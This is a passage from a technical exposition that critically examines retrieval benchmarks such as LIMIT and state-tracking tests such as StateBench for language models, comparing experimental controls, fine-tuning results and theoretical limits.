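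*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* attributes much of the reversal to shortcuts. On QUEST, a model can use what it has learned about Wikipedia topics to find likely answers without applying every condition. LIMIT removes these clues, so it may be the better test of whether a model satisfies the conditions. But most real searches offer such clues, and a test without them can badly underestimate how well a model will perform on those searches.

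LIMIT scores for the same model also vary between laboratories. This study measured 93.0% for GTE-ModernColBERT, while Weller and colleagues reported 54.8% and S and colleagues 59.3%. The study suggests that differences in dataset handling or scoring may be responsible. Scores that vary this much for one model can't reliably predict its performance on other tasks.

LIMIT is better at predicting differences between types of model. Multi-vector models beat single-vector models on LIMIT, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* reports that they also lead on BrowseComp+ and ViDoRe v3, which test agentic and multimodal search. The evidence from QUEST is mixed. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, finds more of the answers in the first 20 results than E5-base-v2, a single-vector model of similar size (18.9% against 16.6%), but fewer in the first 100.

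Even a strong correlation could be misleading, because a model that is better in general may do well on both LIMIT and a real task for unrelated reasons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same ability. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely on tests with a similar format than on tests of the same subject. LIMIT scores would support the claim of prediction only if they improved on a forecast based on model size and ordinary benchmark scores.

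### Questions to ask about a claim of realism

- Is the claim about wording, structure, frequency or prediction, and does the evidence address that claim?
- Did users write the queries, or did a researcher or a program compose them? If people checked them afterwards, did they judge only the wording or also whether anyone would ask?
- Does the test contain the feature, such as logical operators, that supposedly makes real queries hard?
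- How do the documents compare with real ones in length, in how well their contents fit together, and in how many of them answer a typical query?
- Do the frequency figures count what people ask for or only what they could ask for?
- Would a working system give this job to the kind of model under test, or would it use a database filter, a keyword index or several simpler searches?
- Has anyone run the same models on this test and on a sample of real work? If the scores agree, do they still agree among models of similar size and general ability?
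- Do independent groups get similar scores for the same model?

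## Running the test with controls that separate the causes of failure

LIMIT's low scores could come from dimension, learnability, unfamiliar input or a fault in the test. A control is an extra run or a changed version of the test that rules one of these explanations in or out.

### LIMIT's headline scores

Weller and colleagues tested six single-vector models at their full embedding dimension, along with BM25 keyword search and the multi-vector model GTE-ModernColBERT ("ColBERT" from here on). The last row shows the average score a random ordering would get.

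| System | Dimensions | 46 documents, recall@2 | 50,000 documents, recall@2 | 50,000 documents, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 19.4% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
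| ColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | one per vocabulary word | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| Random ordering | | 4.3% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

On the full version, no single-vector model finds even 20% of the right documents in its first 100 results. On the small version, the best of these models misses almost half of the right documents in its first two results.

The two versions also control for collection size, because they have the same queries and answers. A single-vector model embeds each text separately, so the 46 people who are answers to the queries get the same scores in both versions. Promptriever's drop from 54.3% to 3.0% therefore comes entirely from added people who don't like the item but outscore someone who does. Its errors on the small version must have another cause, because that collection contains only the 46 people. The models thus have trouble both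 telling the 46 people apart and keeping everyone else out of the top results.

### Other architectures

BM25's near-perfect scores show that the answer key is sound and the documents contain the necessary information. Weller and colleagues also gave all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. These results rule out ambiguous wording and wrong labels as the main cause of the low scores.

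The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ColBERT don't show that dimension is the cause, because these systems differ from single-vector embedding models in many other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the queries and documents together, which would be far too slow to search millions of documents. ColBERT has different training data and a different underlying network from the single-vector models in the table.

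*SPARSEUP* (2026) compares retrieval models more closely, using several types built on the same underlying network and trained on the same data. On the full version of LIMIT, the single-vector model has a recall@2 of 0.8% and the multi-vector model 74.2%. At recall@100, the scores are 6.8% and 96.2%. On most of the other tests, the two models' recall@100 scores are within four points. Model size and training data therefore can't explain the gap on LIMIT, so it must come from how the models store and compare texts.

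The same comparison weakens the suggestion by Weller and colleagues that BM25 does well because its vectors have so many dimensions. The sparse models in *SPARSEUP* also give each text one very long vector, with a weight for each entry in a vocabulary. The paper's two versions reach only 8.1% and 28.2% recall@2, so having many dimensions is evidently not enough to do well.

### Synonyms

To test how much BM25 depends on exact words, Weller and colleagues replaced every item in the 46 documents with a synonym and left the queries unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3, and ended up below the scores of most single-vector models.

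This control shows that BM25's high score comes from word matching, not from a general advantage in search. It also helps separate the effect of wording from that of dimension, although Weller and colleagues don't use it that way. The synonym version has the same relevance matrix as the original, so it needs exactly the same number of dimensions, yet Qwen3 lost more than a third of its score. At least that part of its performance depends on the wording of the items. Some of the loss may be due to poor synonyms, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the new items, could use a more general term when it found no good synonym.

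### Shortened embeddings

Weller and colleagues found that scores rise as embeddings get longer, and they conclude that performance depends crucially on dimension. They tested this by keeping only the first 32 numbers of each embedding, then the first 64, and so on. Promptriever's recall@2 on the small version rose from 6.1% at 32 dimensions to 38.0% at 1,024 and 54.3% at 4,096.

But cutting an embedding also throws away whatever the model stored in the removed positions. Some developers train their models so that the first part of an embedding works on its own. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of this training lowers other models' scores at short lengths.

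Dimension matters less in comparisons between models. Promptriever gets 27.0% when cut to 512 dimensions, while Qwen3 gets 19.0% with all 4,096. Three research groups have tested different sizes of Qwen3 on the full version. The models with 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions had a recall@2 of 0.8%, 1.5% and 0.8%, so quadrupling the dimension made no clear difference.

A cleaner control is to train a separate model for each embedding length. In another experiment, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model ModernBERT-embed-large on LIMIT's test queries, with outputs from 32 to 1,024 numbers long. The 32-dimensional model reached a recall@2 of 85.5%, and the 1,024-dimensional one reached 96.5%. These scores are a good measure of capacity but not of search quality, because the models were trained on the test queries. An encoder working from text fitted most of LIMIT into 32 dimensions,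 while Promptriever scored 3.0% with 4,096.

### Cleaner items

S and colleagues used Atomic LIMIT, their version with dissimilar single-token items, to check whether awkward items were to blame.

| Model | Recall@2 on LIMIT | Recall@2 on Atomic LIMIT | Recall@100 on LIMIT | Recall@100 on Atomic LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (single-vector) | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| ColBERT (multi-vector) | 27.4% | 96.8% | 59.3% | 99.2% |

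The change removes nearly all of ColBERT's errors, so its middling score on LIMIT is weak evidence about multi-vector models in general. The single-vector model gains very little, so confusing items are not the main cause of its failure. This control can't show which feature of the items caused ColBERT's errors, because Atomic LIMIT changes the items' token count and similarity at the same time. It also shortens the documents.

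### Two fine-tuning experiments with opposite conclusions

If models fail because they have rarely seen documents like LIMIT's, some training on similar documents should help. Weller and colleagues saw almost no improvement from such training and ruled out this explanation, but S and colleagues saw a large improvement and concluded that unfamiliar input was a major cause.

| | Weller and colleagues | S and colleagues |
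|---|---|---|
| Model | ModernBERT-embed-large | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Training data | About 2,000 artificial examples about items that are not in the test | 848 queries about other items, with LIMIT's own 50,000 documents |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers shown for each query | Other documents in the batch | 30 random documents |
| Recall@10 before training | Near zero | 1.2% |
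| Recall@10 after training | 2.8% | 39.7% |

The training data in the right-hand column follow the appendix of the paper by S and colleagues, but a footnote in the paper describes a random split of LIMIT's data. In both descriptions, the model trained on the same collection of documents that it later had to search.

That matters because a model can raise its score just by learning which 46 people ever answer a query. If it ranks them first in random order, each right answer has a *k*/46 chance of being in the first *k* results, for *k* up to 46, so its expected recall@10 is 10/46, or 21.7%.

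The table compares this baseline with the scores of fine-tuned single-vector models on the full version of LIMIT. Weller and colleagues report no recall@50.

| Training data | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: knows only the 46 people | 4.3% | 21.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Main run (S and colleagues) | 12.5% | 39.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Split LIMIT (S and colleagues) | 4.8% | 18.0% | 100% | 100% |
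| Permuted LIMIT (S and colleagues) | 6.7% | 25.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Fresh LIMIT (S and colleagues) | 18.8% | 38.9% | 73.9% | 86.1% |
| New items (Weller and colleagues) | 1.0% | 2.8% | | 11.2% |

A model that knew only which 46 people to choose from would get more than half of the 39.7% in the main run. The fine-tuned model did learn something more, since its recall@2 is almost three times the baseline. But in Weller and colleagues' tests on the 46-document version, a larger Qwen3 model cut to 1,024 dimensions had a recall@2 of 17.8% and a recall@10 of 48.7% without fine-tuning. The smaller, fine-tuned model was in effect choosing among the same 46 people and did worse, so the training may not have improved its ability to tell them apart.

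The Split LIMIT run trains on 800 of LIMIT's queries and tests on the other 200, and its scores are about what the baseline predicts. Permuted LIMIT keeps the test queries but reassigns the queried items among the documents, so a model can't memorize which person likes what. It can still learn who the 46 people are, and its scores are only slightly above the baseline.

Fresh LIMIT removes that shortcut. S and colleagues kept the 1,000 test queries but generated 50,000 new documents, with a new set of 46 people as the answers. Memorizing those people doesn't help a model on the original test. The model can still learn which items appear in queries and look for documents that list many of them, which would pick out the original 46. But doing this perfectly would give a recall@2 of only 4.3%, and the model reached 18.8%, so at least part of the improvement must come from better matching between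 items and documents. This run doesn't show that the model could match new items, because it had practiced on every test query.

Two further runs tested that directly. After training on LIMIT, the single-vector model found none of the right documents on Atomic LIMIT, even with 100 results, compared with 7.1% before training. S and colleagues then trained the model on Two LIMIT, a set of about 1.7 million queries, each for documents containing either of two named items. This raised its recall@2 on Atomic LIMIT from 2.2% to 21.7%.

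So the Fresh LIMIT and Two LIMIT runs, not the 40% figure, give some support to the claim that unfamiliar input plays a part. Weller and colleagues ruled it out too quickly, from one model and one small training set. Their run does show that a modest amount of training isn't enough for a single-vector model. ColBERT needed much less help, reaching 100% recall@2 on LIMIT and 99.9% on Atomic LIMIT after training on LIMIT.

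### The cost of fine-tuning on LIMIT

S and colleagues also measured what the training did to ordinary search, using MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions and passages.

| Model and training data | MS MARCO recall@100 before | MS MARCO recall@100 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, trained on LIMIT | 63.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, trained on Two LIMIT | 63.1% | 22.8% |
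| ColBERT, trained on LIMIT | 83.0% | 82.0% |

The single-vector model lost about 40% of its recall after training on LIMIT and almost two-thirds after training on Two LIMIT, the set that helped it most with new items. Losses this large would rule out deploying the model, even with a better LIMIT score. S and colleagues take the contrast with ColBERT as a sign of a fundamental limitation of single-vector models, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they trained on LIMIT-like data alone. Mixing in ordinary search data, a common way to prevent such forgetting, might have preserved much of the original performance.

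### Finding the best possible query vector

Fine-tuning experiments can't separate a bad set of document vectors from a query encoder that makes poor use of a good one. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum and colleagues separate them with their ranking support vector machine, which looks for the best query vector while the document vectors stay frozen. For a query vector *q*, it minimizes

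½‖*q*‖² + α Σ ξ_pn, subject to *q* · (*x*_p − *x*_n) ≥ 1 − ξ_pn and ξ_pn ≥ 0.

Here *x*_p is the vector of a relevant document, *x*_n is the vector of an irrelevant one, and there is one constraint for every such pair. The number ξ_pn measures how far the pair falls short of the required gap, and α sets the penalty for that shortfall. If every ξ_pn is zero, *q* ranks all the relevant documents first, which proves that the frozen vectors can support a perfect answer.

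The next table gives recall@2 on LIMIT, with 700 queries for training and 300 held out. DistilBERT is a small single-vector model with 768 dimensions.

| Model | Best possible with frozen document vectors | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, training queries | Fine-tuned, held-out queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 6.8% |
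| ColBERT | not tested | 52.5% | 100% | 99.8% |

The document vectors allow a perfect score, even in the small model. Qwen3 answers all 700 training queries correctly, so it can represent those answers and training can find parameters that produce them. It fails on queries it hasn't seen, even though every correct answer to them also appeared in training. This is direct evidence that the difficulty on LIMIT is generalizing from one query to another.

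The held-out scores of the two single-vector models are close to the 4.3% baseline, but probably for a different reason than in the runs by S and colleagues. Wikum and colleagues report that single-vector encoders stay far below full recall on LIMIT even with 100 results, so these models apparently hadn't learned who the 46 people are.

The fine-tuned Qwen3 model also generalizes poorly on BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning. It averages 98.2% on training queries and 24.5% on held-out ones, though this gap is less surprising because each of the 12 BRIGHT datasets has only 53 to 135 training queries. ColBERT loses its advantage on BRIGHT, where its held-out scores average about 18%. Wikum and colleagues suggest that ColBERT generalizes on LIMIT partly because its scoring method directly matches words in the query with words in the document. Such matching helps much less when relevant documents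 share few words with the query.

The support vector machine is given the right answers, so the experiment proves that good query vectors exist but not that any encoder could compute them from text. Wikum and colleagues also caution that the gap partly reflects their fine-tuning setup.

### What the hardness theorem shows

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a gap like this could persist no matter how much training a model gets. They construct a search task in which each query is a string of *P* bits, one for each possible keyword. A hidden rule turns the query into a short code, and the relevant documents are those whose codes match it exactly or nearly. Each digit of the code records whether the query contains an odd number of certain keywords. Suppose the first digit depends on "waterproof" and "insulated". A query with both words gets a 0, and removing either one changes the digit to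 a 1. Two very similar queries can therefore have completely different answers.

A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute a perfect query vector for every query in this task. But an algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with *P* to do noticeably better than random. The proof constructs a very large family of hidden rules and shows that any one average can distinguish only a few of them from chance.

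The theorem proves that learning can be the obstacle even when the geometry is easy. It doesn't prove that learning was the obstacle on LIMIT, where the rule is only that the item must be on the person's list. ColBERT learned that rule from 700 queries. Wikum and colleagues say their task is contrived and may not resemble real searches.

The theorem also does not cover every way of learning. An appendix shows that an algorithm examining individual examples can recover the hidden rule from about 2*P* of them by solving a system of linear equations, in time proportional to *P*³. The usual method of training neural networks counts as learning from averages only under certain conditions on batch size and numerical precision. A designer who cites the theorem to explain a low score would have to show that the task hides its rule in a similar way and that the training meets those conditions.

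### Why a larger collection lowers scores

S and colleagues explain the effect of collection size with a measure of how well a model separates the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents:

*G* = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the relevant and irrelevant documents, and σ₋ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. They found that irrelevant scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the chance that an irrelevant document outscores a relevant one falls roughly exponentially with *G*².

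Adding more documents of the same kind leaves *G* unchanged but makes it more likely that some irrelevant document will outscore a relevant one by chance. If *G* is 3, an irrelevant document outscores an average relevant one about 0.13% of the time. That will rarely happen among the 44 irrelevant documents in the small version of LIMIT. Among the 49,998 in the full version, about 67 will outscore the relevant document and push it out of the top ten.

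A simplified model shows how *G* depends on dimension and document length. Suppose that every item has a random direction in *D* dimensions, and a text's embedding is the sum of its items' vectors, scaled to length one. For a query with *m* items and a document with *n* items, *K* of them shared,

*G* ≈ *K* √(*D* / (*mn*)).

In LIMIT, *K* and *m* are 1 and *n* is 48. The matching item contributes 1/√48, or about 0.14, to the document's score because it shares the vector with 47 others. The scores of irrelevant documents vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*D*, which is about 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions. This gives a *G* of about 4.6. Longer lists reduce *G* and more dimensions increase it, so dimension matters here as protection against noise, not as a hard limit.

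But this effect alone can't account for LIMIT's scores. In the simplified model, 1,024 dimensions and 50,000 documents would give a recall@2 of roughly two-thirds and a recall@100 of about 96%. The real Qwen3 model with 1,024 dimensions gets 0.8% and 2.7%. One reason is that its item vectors are far from random. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost perpendicular, while the model's vectors for "feta cheese" and "wrestling" are 62 degrees apart. Training on LIMIT reduced that angle to 45 degrees but moved "black tea" and "iced tea" farther apart. In ColBERT, the same training widened the angle for all four item pairs that S and colleagues list, from 15–20 degrees to 50–62 degrees.

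Multi-vector models are affected less because the matching item has its own vector. In the simplified model, that vector contributes 1 to the score, however long the list is. An irrelevant document gets the highest of 48 chance similarities, which is only about 0.2 with ColBERT's 128 dimensions per token and grows very slowly as the list gets longer.

S and colleagues also made a first check on real data by adding a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts. Recall@10 fell by about 20% for single-vector embeddings. Reports of scores on tests like LIMIT should therefore include several collection sizes, since otherwise readers can't tell how much of the failure is due to crowding.

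### One model with two kinds of output

In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, multi-vector models also lead on ANDOR, the shopping test, which does not share LIMIT's small pool of answers. Before fine-tuning, ColBERT's recall@2 is 1.8 times that of Cohere Embed v4, the best single-vector model in the comparison, and almost 18 times that of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

Fine-tuning on 800 training queries helps every model but leaves ColBERT with about twice the recall@2 of either Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B or Snowflake Arctic Embed. The table shows recall@100 after fine-tuning for the versions where shoppers accept the fewest and the most values per category.

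| Model | Fewest accepted values | Most accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | 91.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 68.0% | 14.4% |

These models differ in their underlying networks and original training, so the ANDOR team added a paired comparison. Jina Embeddings v4 has one underlying network with two output heads, which turn the network's results into embeddings. One head produces a single vector of 2,048 numbers, and the other produces 128 numbers per token. The team fine-tuned both heads together, starting from the same parameters and using the same batches of data. After fine-tuning, the multi-vector head had about 105% higher recall@2, 84% higher recall@10 and 62% higher recall@100 than the single-vector head. The single-vector head's recall@2 after fine-tuning was only about equal to the multi-vector head's before fine-tuning.

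Joint training could have handicapped one of the heads, for example because the single-vector head also had to work at shorter lengths. The team also trained the two heads separately, each with its own settings, to check this. With separate training, the multi-vector head's recall@2 was 2.07 times the single-vector head's, compared with 2.05 times under joint training.

This is the best control in either benchmark for differences between models. It rules out the underlying network, the original training data and the fine-tuning data as causes of the gap. But the multi-vector head also stores far more information, keeping 19,200 numbers for a 150-token product description, over nine times as many as the single-vector head.

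The team calls the comparison its strongest evidence of a fundamental gap in what the two kinds of embedding can represent. But five dimensions are enough for ANDOR's test queries, so a proven limit can't explain the difference in results on those queries. The difference could come from how easily each head learns the rule and applies it to new queries. The training settings may matter too. The single-vector runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) less than a hundredth of the one Weller and colleagues used, although the team reports that its models had stopped improving.

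Testing the single-vector head on the 800 queries it was trained on would help narrow down the cause of its failure. A high score would suggest poor generalization, as with Qwen3 on LIMIT. A low score would suggest a problem with the encoder or its training, because 2,048 dimensions are more than enough for 800 queries.

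## A second worked case: tests of state tracking in language models

Language models that generate text also have proven limits. The best-studied one concerns state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a long sequence of updates, such as the position on a chessboard after forty moves. Researchers have built tests of this limit using much the same steps as LIMIT, and some of the same problems have come up.

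### Five cups

The hardest form of the task is like a shell game with five cups in a row, in which someone swaps two cups at a time.

| Update | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | C B E D A |

Each step is easy, but the order matters. The same four swaps in reverse order give E B A D C, with cup A in third place instead of last, so you can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs. The 120 possible reorderings of five objects form a group called S5, and the S5 word problem is the task of combining a sequence of them.

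The problem has several ordinary forms. A story can contain sentences like "Alice and Bob swapped rooms", and a line of Python such as `a, b = b, a` swaps two variables. Chess games are another form if the notation gives only squares. If White has a queen on a1 and a rook on b1, the moves a1–b2, b1–a1 and b2–b1 exchange the two pieces without naming either, so the reader has to keep track of which is which. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2022) found that transformers trained only on move sequences learned to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy, given enough training games. The proven limit doesn't rule this out, because it concerns sequences of unlimited length.

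### Why five objects are harder than four

The proof compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how each part of a transformer layer can be replaced by a small circuit, with majority gates doing the averaging that attention requires. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. If it answers at once and its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in TC0.

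The S5 word problem belongs to a class called NC1, which also contains the evaluation of logical formulas. In 1989 David Barrington proved that it is among the hardest problems in that class, by turning formulas into sequences of reorderings. His trick for "x and y" uses two reorderings, P and Q:

1. Apply P if x is true, then Q if y is true.
2. Undo P if x is true, then undo Q if y is true.
3. If either x or y is false, everything cancels and the objects end where they started. If both are true, some objects stay moved, provided that P and Q give different results in different orders.
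4. With five objects, a suitable choice of P and Q leaves a reordering that can itself serve as P or Q in a larger formula, so the trick works at any depth of nesting.

With four objects, the leftover reorderings become simpler at each level, and at the third level they always cancel. Mathematicians call groups with this property soluble. TC0 circuits can track reorderings in such groups, so they can track a shell game with four cups.

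If TC0 circuits could solve the S5 word problem, they could solve everything in NC1. Most researchers believe they can't, but nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, so the limit is conditional. The refutations of October 2026 leave this conjecture open.

Unlike LIMIT's theorem, this one has implications for how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose a test picks each update at random from all 120 reorderings. Adding a random reordering to each update and undoing it in the next disguises any particular sequence as a random one. The final result then differs only by the last added reordering, which is easy to remove. If a model solved clearly more than half of all random sequences, a majority vote over its answers to many disguised versions could therefore solve any given sequence. These extra steps can be done in TC0. If the conjecture also holds for circuits designed separately for each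 input length, accuracy on random sequences can't stay above one half by any fixed amount as the sequences get longer.

### Whether a finite test lies beyond the limit

The theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. Lee (2026) notes in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* that the theorem doesn't establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

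A deep enough transformer can handle any given length by combining neighboring updates in pairs. A thousand swaps become 500 reorderings, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Each round takes a fixed number of layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that language models trained to compose permutations learn one of two mechanisms, one of which closely resembles this pairwise method.

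StateBench, the main benchmark in this area, has sequences of up to 64,000 updates, which would take 16 rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer model would be deep enough. The theorem doesn't give the number of layers a round takes in a real model, so it can't show that a test of any particular length is beyond that model's limit.

### The opposite limit of recurrent models

Recurrent models can update a record of the cups after every swap. Whether they can do this for any length depends on the kind of update they allow. In the recurrent design Gated DeltaNet (GDN), each token multiplies the memory by a matrix. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give a two-number example. The original design can average two stored numbers but can't exchange them. Doubling one term in the formula turns the averaging matrix into one that swaps them:

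½ [1 1; 1 1] becomes [0 1; 1 0].

The second matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so it reverses the direction of some vector. GDN models that allow negative eigenvalues can track any system with finitely many states. Mamba and S4, two earlier recurrent designs, are limited to TC0, as transformers are.

All recurrent models share the memory limit behind the copying tests of 2024. A GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers, or 1.05 MiB, however long the input is. A full attention layer of the kind the paper compares it with stores 512 MiB after 32,000 tokens, and its memory keeps growing with the input. One GDN layer can hold at most about 8.8 million bits, so it can't preserve a random list that takes more bits than that for later lookup.

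The lookup tests were far shorter, though. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to return one entry from a list of random bits. The transformer stayed near perfect, while the purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. The recurrent model's memory was large enough, since eight 16-bit numbers can store 128 bits, so it had a learning problem at these lengths.

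The same study trained models to track swapped variables in short programs. The recurrent model with negative eigenvalues kept near-perfect accuracy up to 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model scored 22% at 128 updates, about the same as guessing among five values. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between transformers and suitable recurrent models on program traces that print some of the intermediate values.

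### How the protocol decides whether the theorem applies

The TC0 limit covers transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps. A model that first writes down the row of cups after each swap has an easier task, because each step needs only the previous row and the next swap. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that what the model can compute depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to TC0. A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for S5, and a polynomial number is enough for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

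Extra depth also helps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve S5 without writing out intermediate steps. Blank filler tokens don't have this effect, because they add parallel work but no sequential steps.

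| What the model may do before answering | Does the TC0 limit apply? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Process blank filler tokens | Yes |
| Write a number of steps that grows only logarithmically | Yes |
| Write at least one step per update | No |
| Repeat its layers a logarithmically growing number of times | No |
| Write a program and run it | No |

Lee's experiments show how much the protocol matters. Given two S5 updates, Qwen3.8-27B found the final state in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it. The TC0 limit can't explain the failures without reasoning, because combining two reorderings takes only one lookup in a 120-by-120 table. In those runs, the model usually just copied the latest update as its answer. With reasoning, it solved every case at 8, 16 and 32 updates, writing about 240 tokens per update. At 256 updates, it got every intermediate state right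 in only one of four cases.

Lee also tested ten models on five Korean documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning, while four models solved none. Sonnet's median reasoning length was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap at both lengths. This matches the theory, in which the work grows in proportion to the input.

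Seven models also took a version of the test in which they only listed the swaps and an ordinary program applied them. All seven solved every document, including models that had solved none by reasoning. So these models could read the swaps reliably, and their errors came from combining them.

### StateBench's four tiers

Most earlier tests covered one kind of tracking at a time. Parity is the shell game with two cups, where each 1 in the string swaps the cups. Bingbin Liu and colleagues introduced the flip-flop test in 2023. In it, a model must recall the last bit written to a one-bit memory after many "ignore" instructions. Transformers made occasional errors on this test even though the rule is very simple. Later work concentrated on S5.

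In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) argue that this focus on the hardest case leaves out easier kinds of state tracking that may matter more in practice. Their benchmark, StateBench, has four tiers. The table shows one step in each tier, starting with *a* = 4 and *b* = 9.

| Tier | Kind of update | Example | Models with a solution for every length |
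|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | A variable never changes | *a* ← 4 | All the types below, including softmax transformers |
| Aperiodic | A variable gets a stated new value | *a* ← 9 | GDN; softmax transformers solve only some cases in the model that best matches their training behavior |
| Soluble | A variable changes by a stated amount | *a* ← *a* + 5 | GDN with negative eigenvalues; transformers with an idealized form of attention |
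| General | A variable takes another's value | *a* ← *b* | GDN with negative eigenvalues |

The last column assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. The idealized attention averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. In the aperiodic row, the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits except when attention adds up values. Theorists often use this model to predict which tasks trained transformers can extend to longer inputs. So, according to the theory, transformers may fail to generalize to longer inputs on tasks two tiers below S5.

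Petty and colleagues generate a general sequence, which mixes swaps with assignments of new values. Each swap takes three assignments and uses a temporary variable. They then rewrite the sequence for the other tiers, keeping the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same. This makes the lower tiers good controls for the general one.

Sequences have 8 to 64,000 assignments and 2, 4, 8 or 16 main variables. The reorderings of up to four objects form a soluble group, so only sequences with 8 or 16 main variables can go beyond soluble tracking. The temporary variable doesn't count as a fifth object, because every swap overwrites its old value. A designer who wants to test the TC0 limit should therefore report results for 8 and 16 variables separately from the rest.

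Each sequence comes in six text formats:

- code that assigns whole numbers to variables
- instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells
- painting cubes
- people moving between rooms
- changing the colors of status lights
- "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated prose, in the style of the long-context test RULER

Every sequence has one correct final state and four wrong ones, so a test can present it as a multiple-choice question or ask the model to write the answer.

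### StateBench's scores

Petty and colleagues first trained six kinds of model with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. These models had to give the final state without intermediate steps, so the theorem applies to the transformers among them.

| Architecture | r-trivial, aperiodic and soluble tiers | General tier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Fail on much longer sequences | Don't fully learn even the training lengths |
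| GDN without negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 assignments | Learns the training lengths but fails beyond them |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 assignments | Works up to about ten times the training length |
| Hybrids of GDN and attention | Near perfect up to 64,000 assignments | Similar to their GDN parts |

Transformers without position information got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Those with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, did not get worse until about ten times that length.

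The pattern in the general tier fits the theorem. But transformers also failed to generalize on the r-trivial tier, where a solution exists for every length, so there they failed to learn it. Researchers who tested only S5 would have found the same gap between transformers and GDN and could easily have attributed all of it to the TC0 limit. GDN with negative eigenvalues also failed on the longest general sequences, even though it can represent the solution.

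GDN without negative eigenvalues did better on the soluble tier than earlier theory suggested. A 2025 theorem had ruled out parity for such models, but it assumed exact arithmetic. Petty and colleagues construct a model that rounds to two decimal places and alternates between the states (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which is enough to tell odd from even. A designer would have to check how real hardware rounds before using the older theorem.

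The second group were pretrained language models that had not been trained on StateBench, including the transformer Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid counterpart, Olmo Hybrid 7B. They chose among the five possible final states without writing any steps. The scores reported here are the best across the six formats. On the aperiodic tier, the two 7B models reached only about 90% and got worse on longer inputs. On the general tier, every model scored no better than chance at every length.

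Olmo Hybrid is an important control because its GDN layers have negative eigenvalues, so the TC0 limit doesn't apply to it. It still scored at chance, so Olmo 3's failure is weak evidence that the limit is responsible.

Wording also mattered, as it did with LIMIT's synonyms. Small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial sequences in the RULER format, but close to chance when the same sequences were written as spreadsheet instructions.

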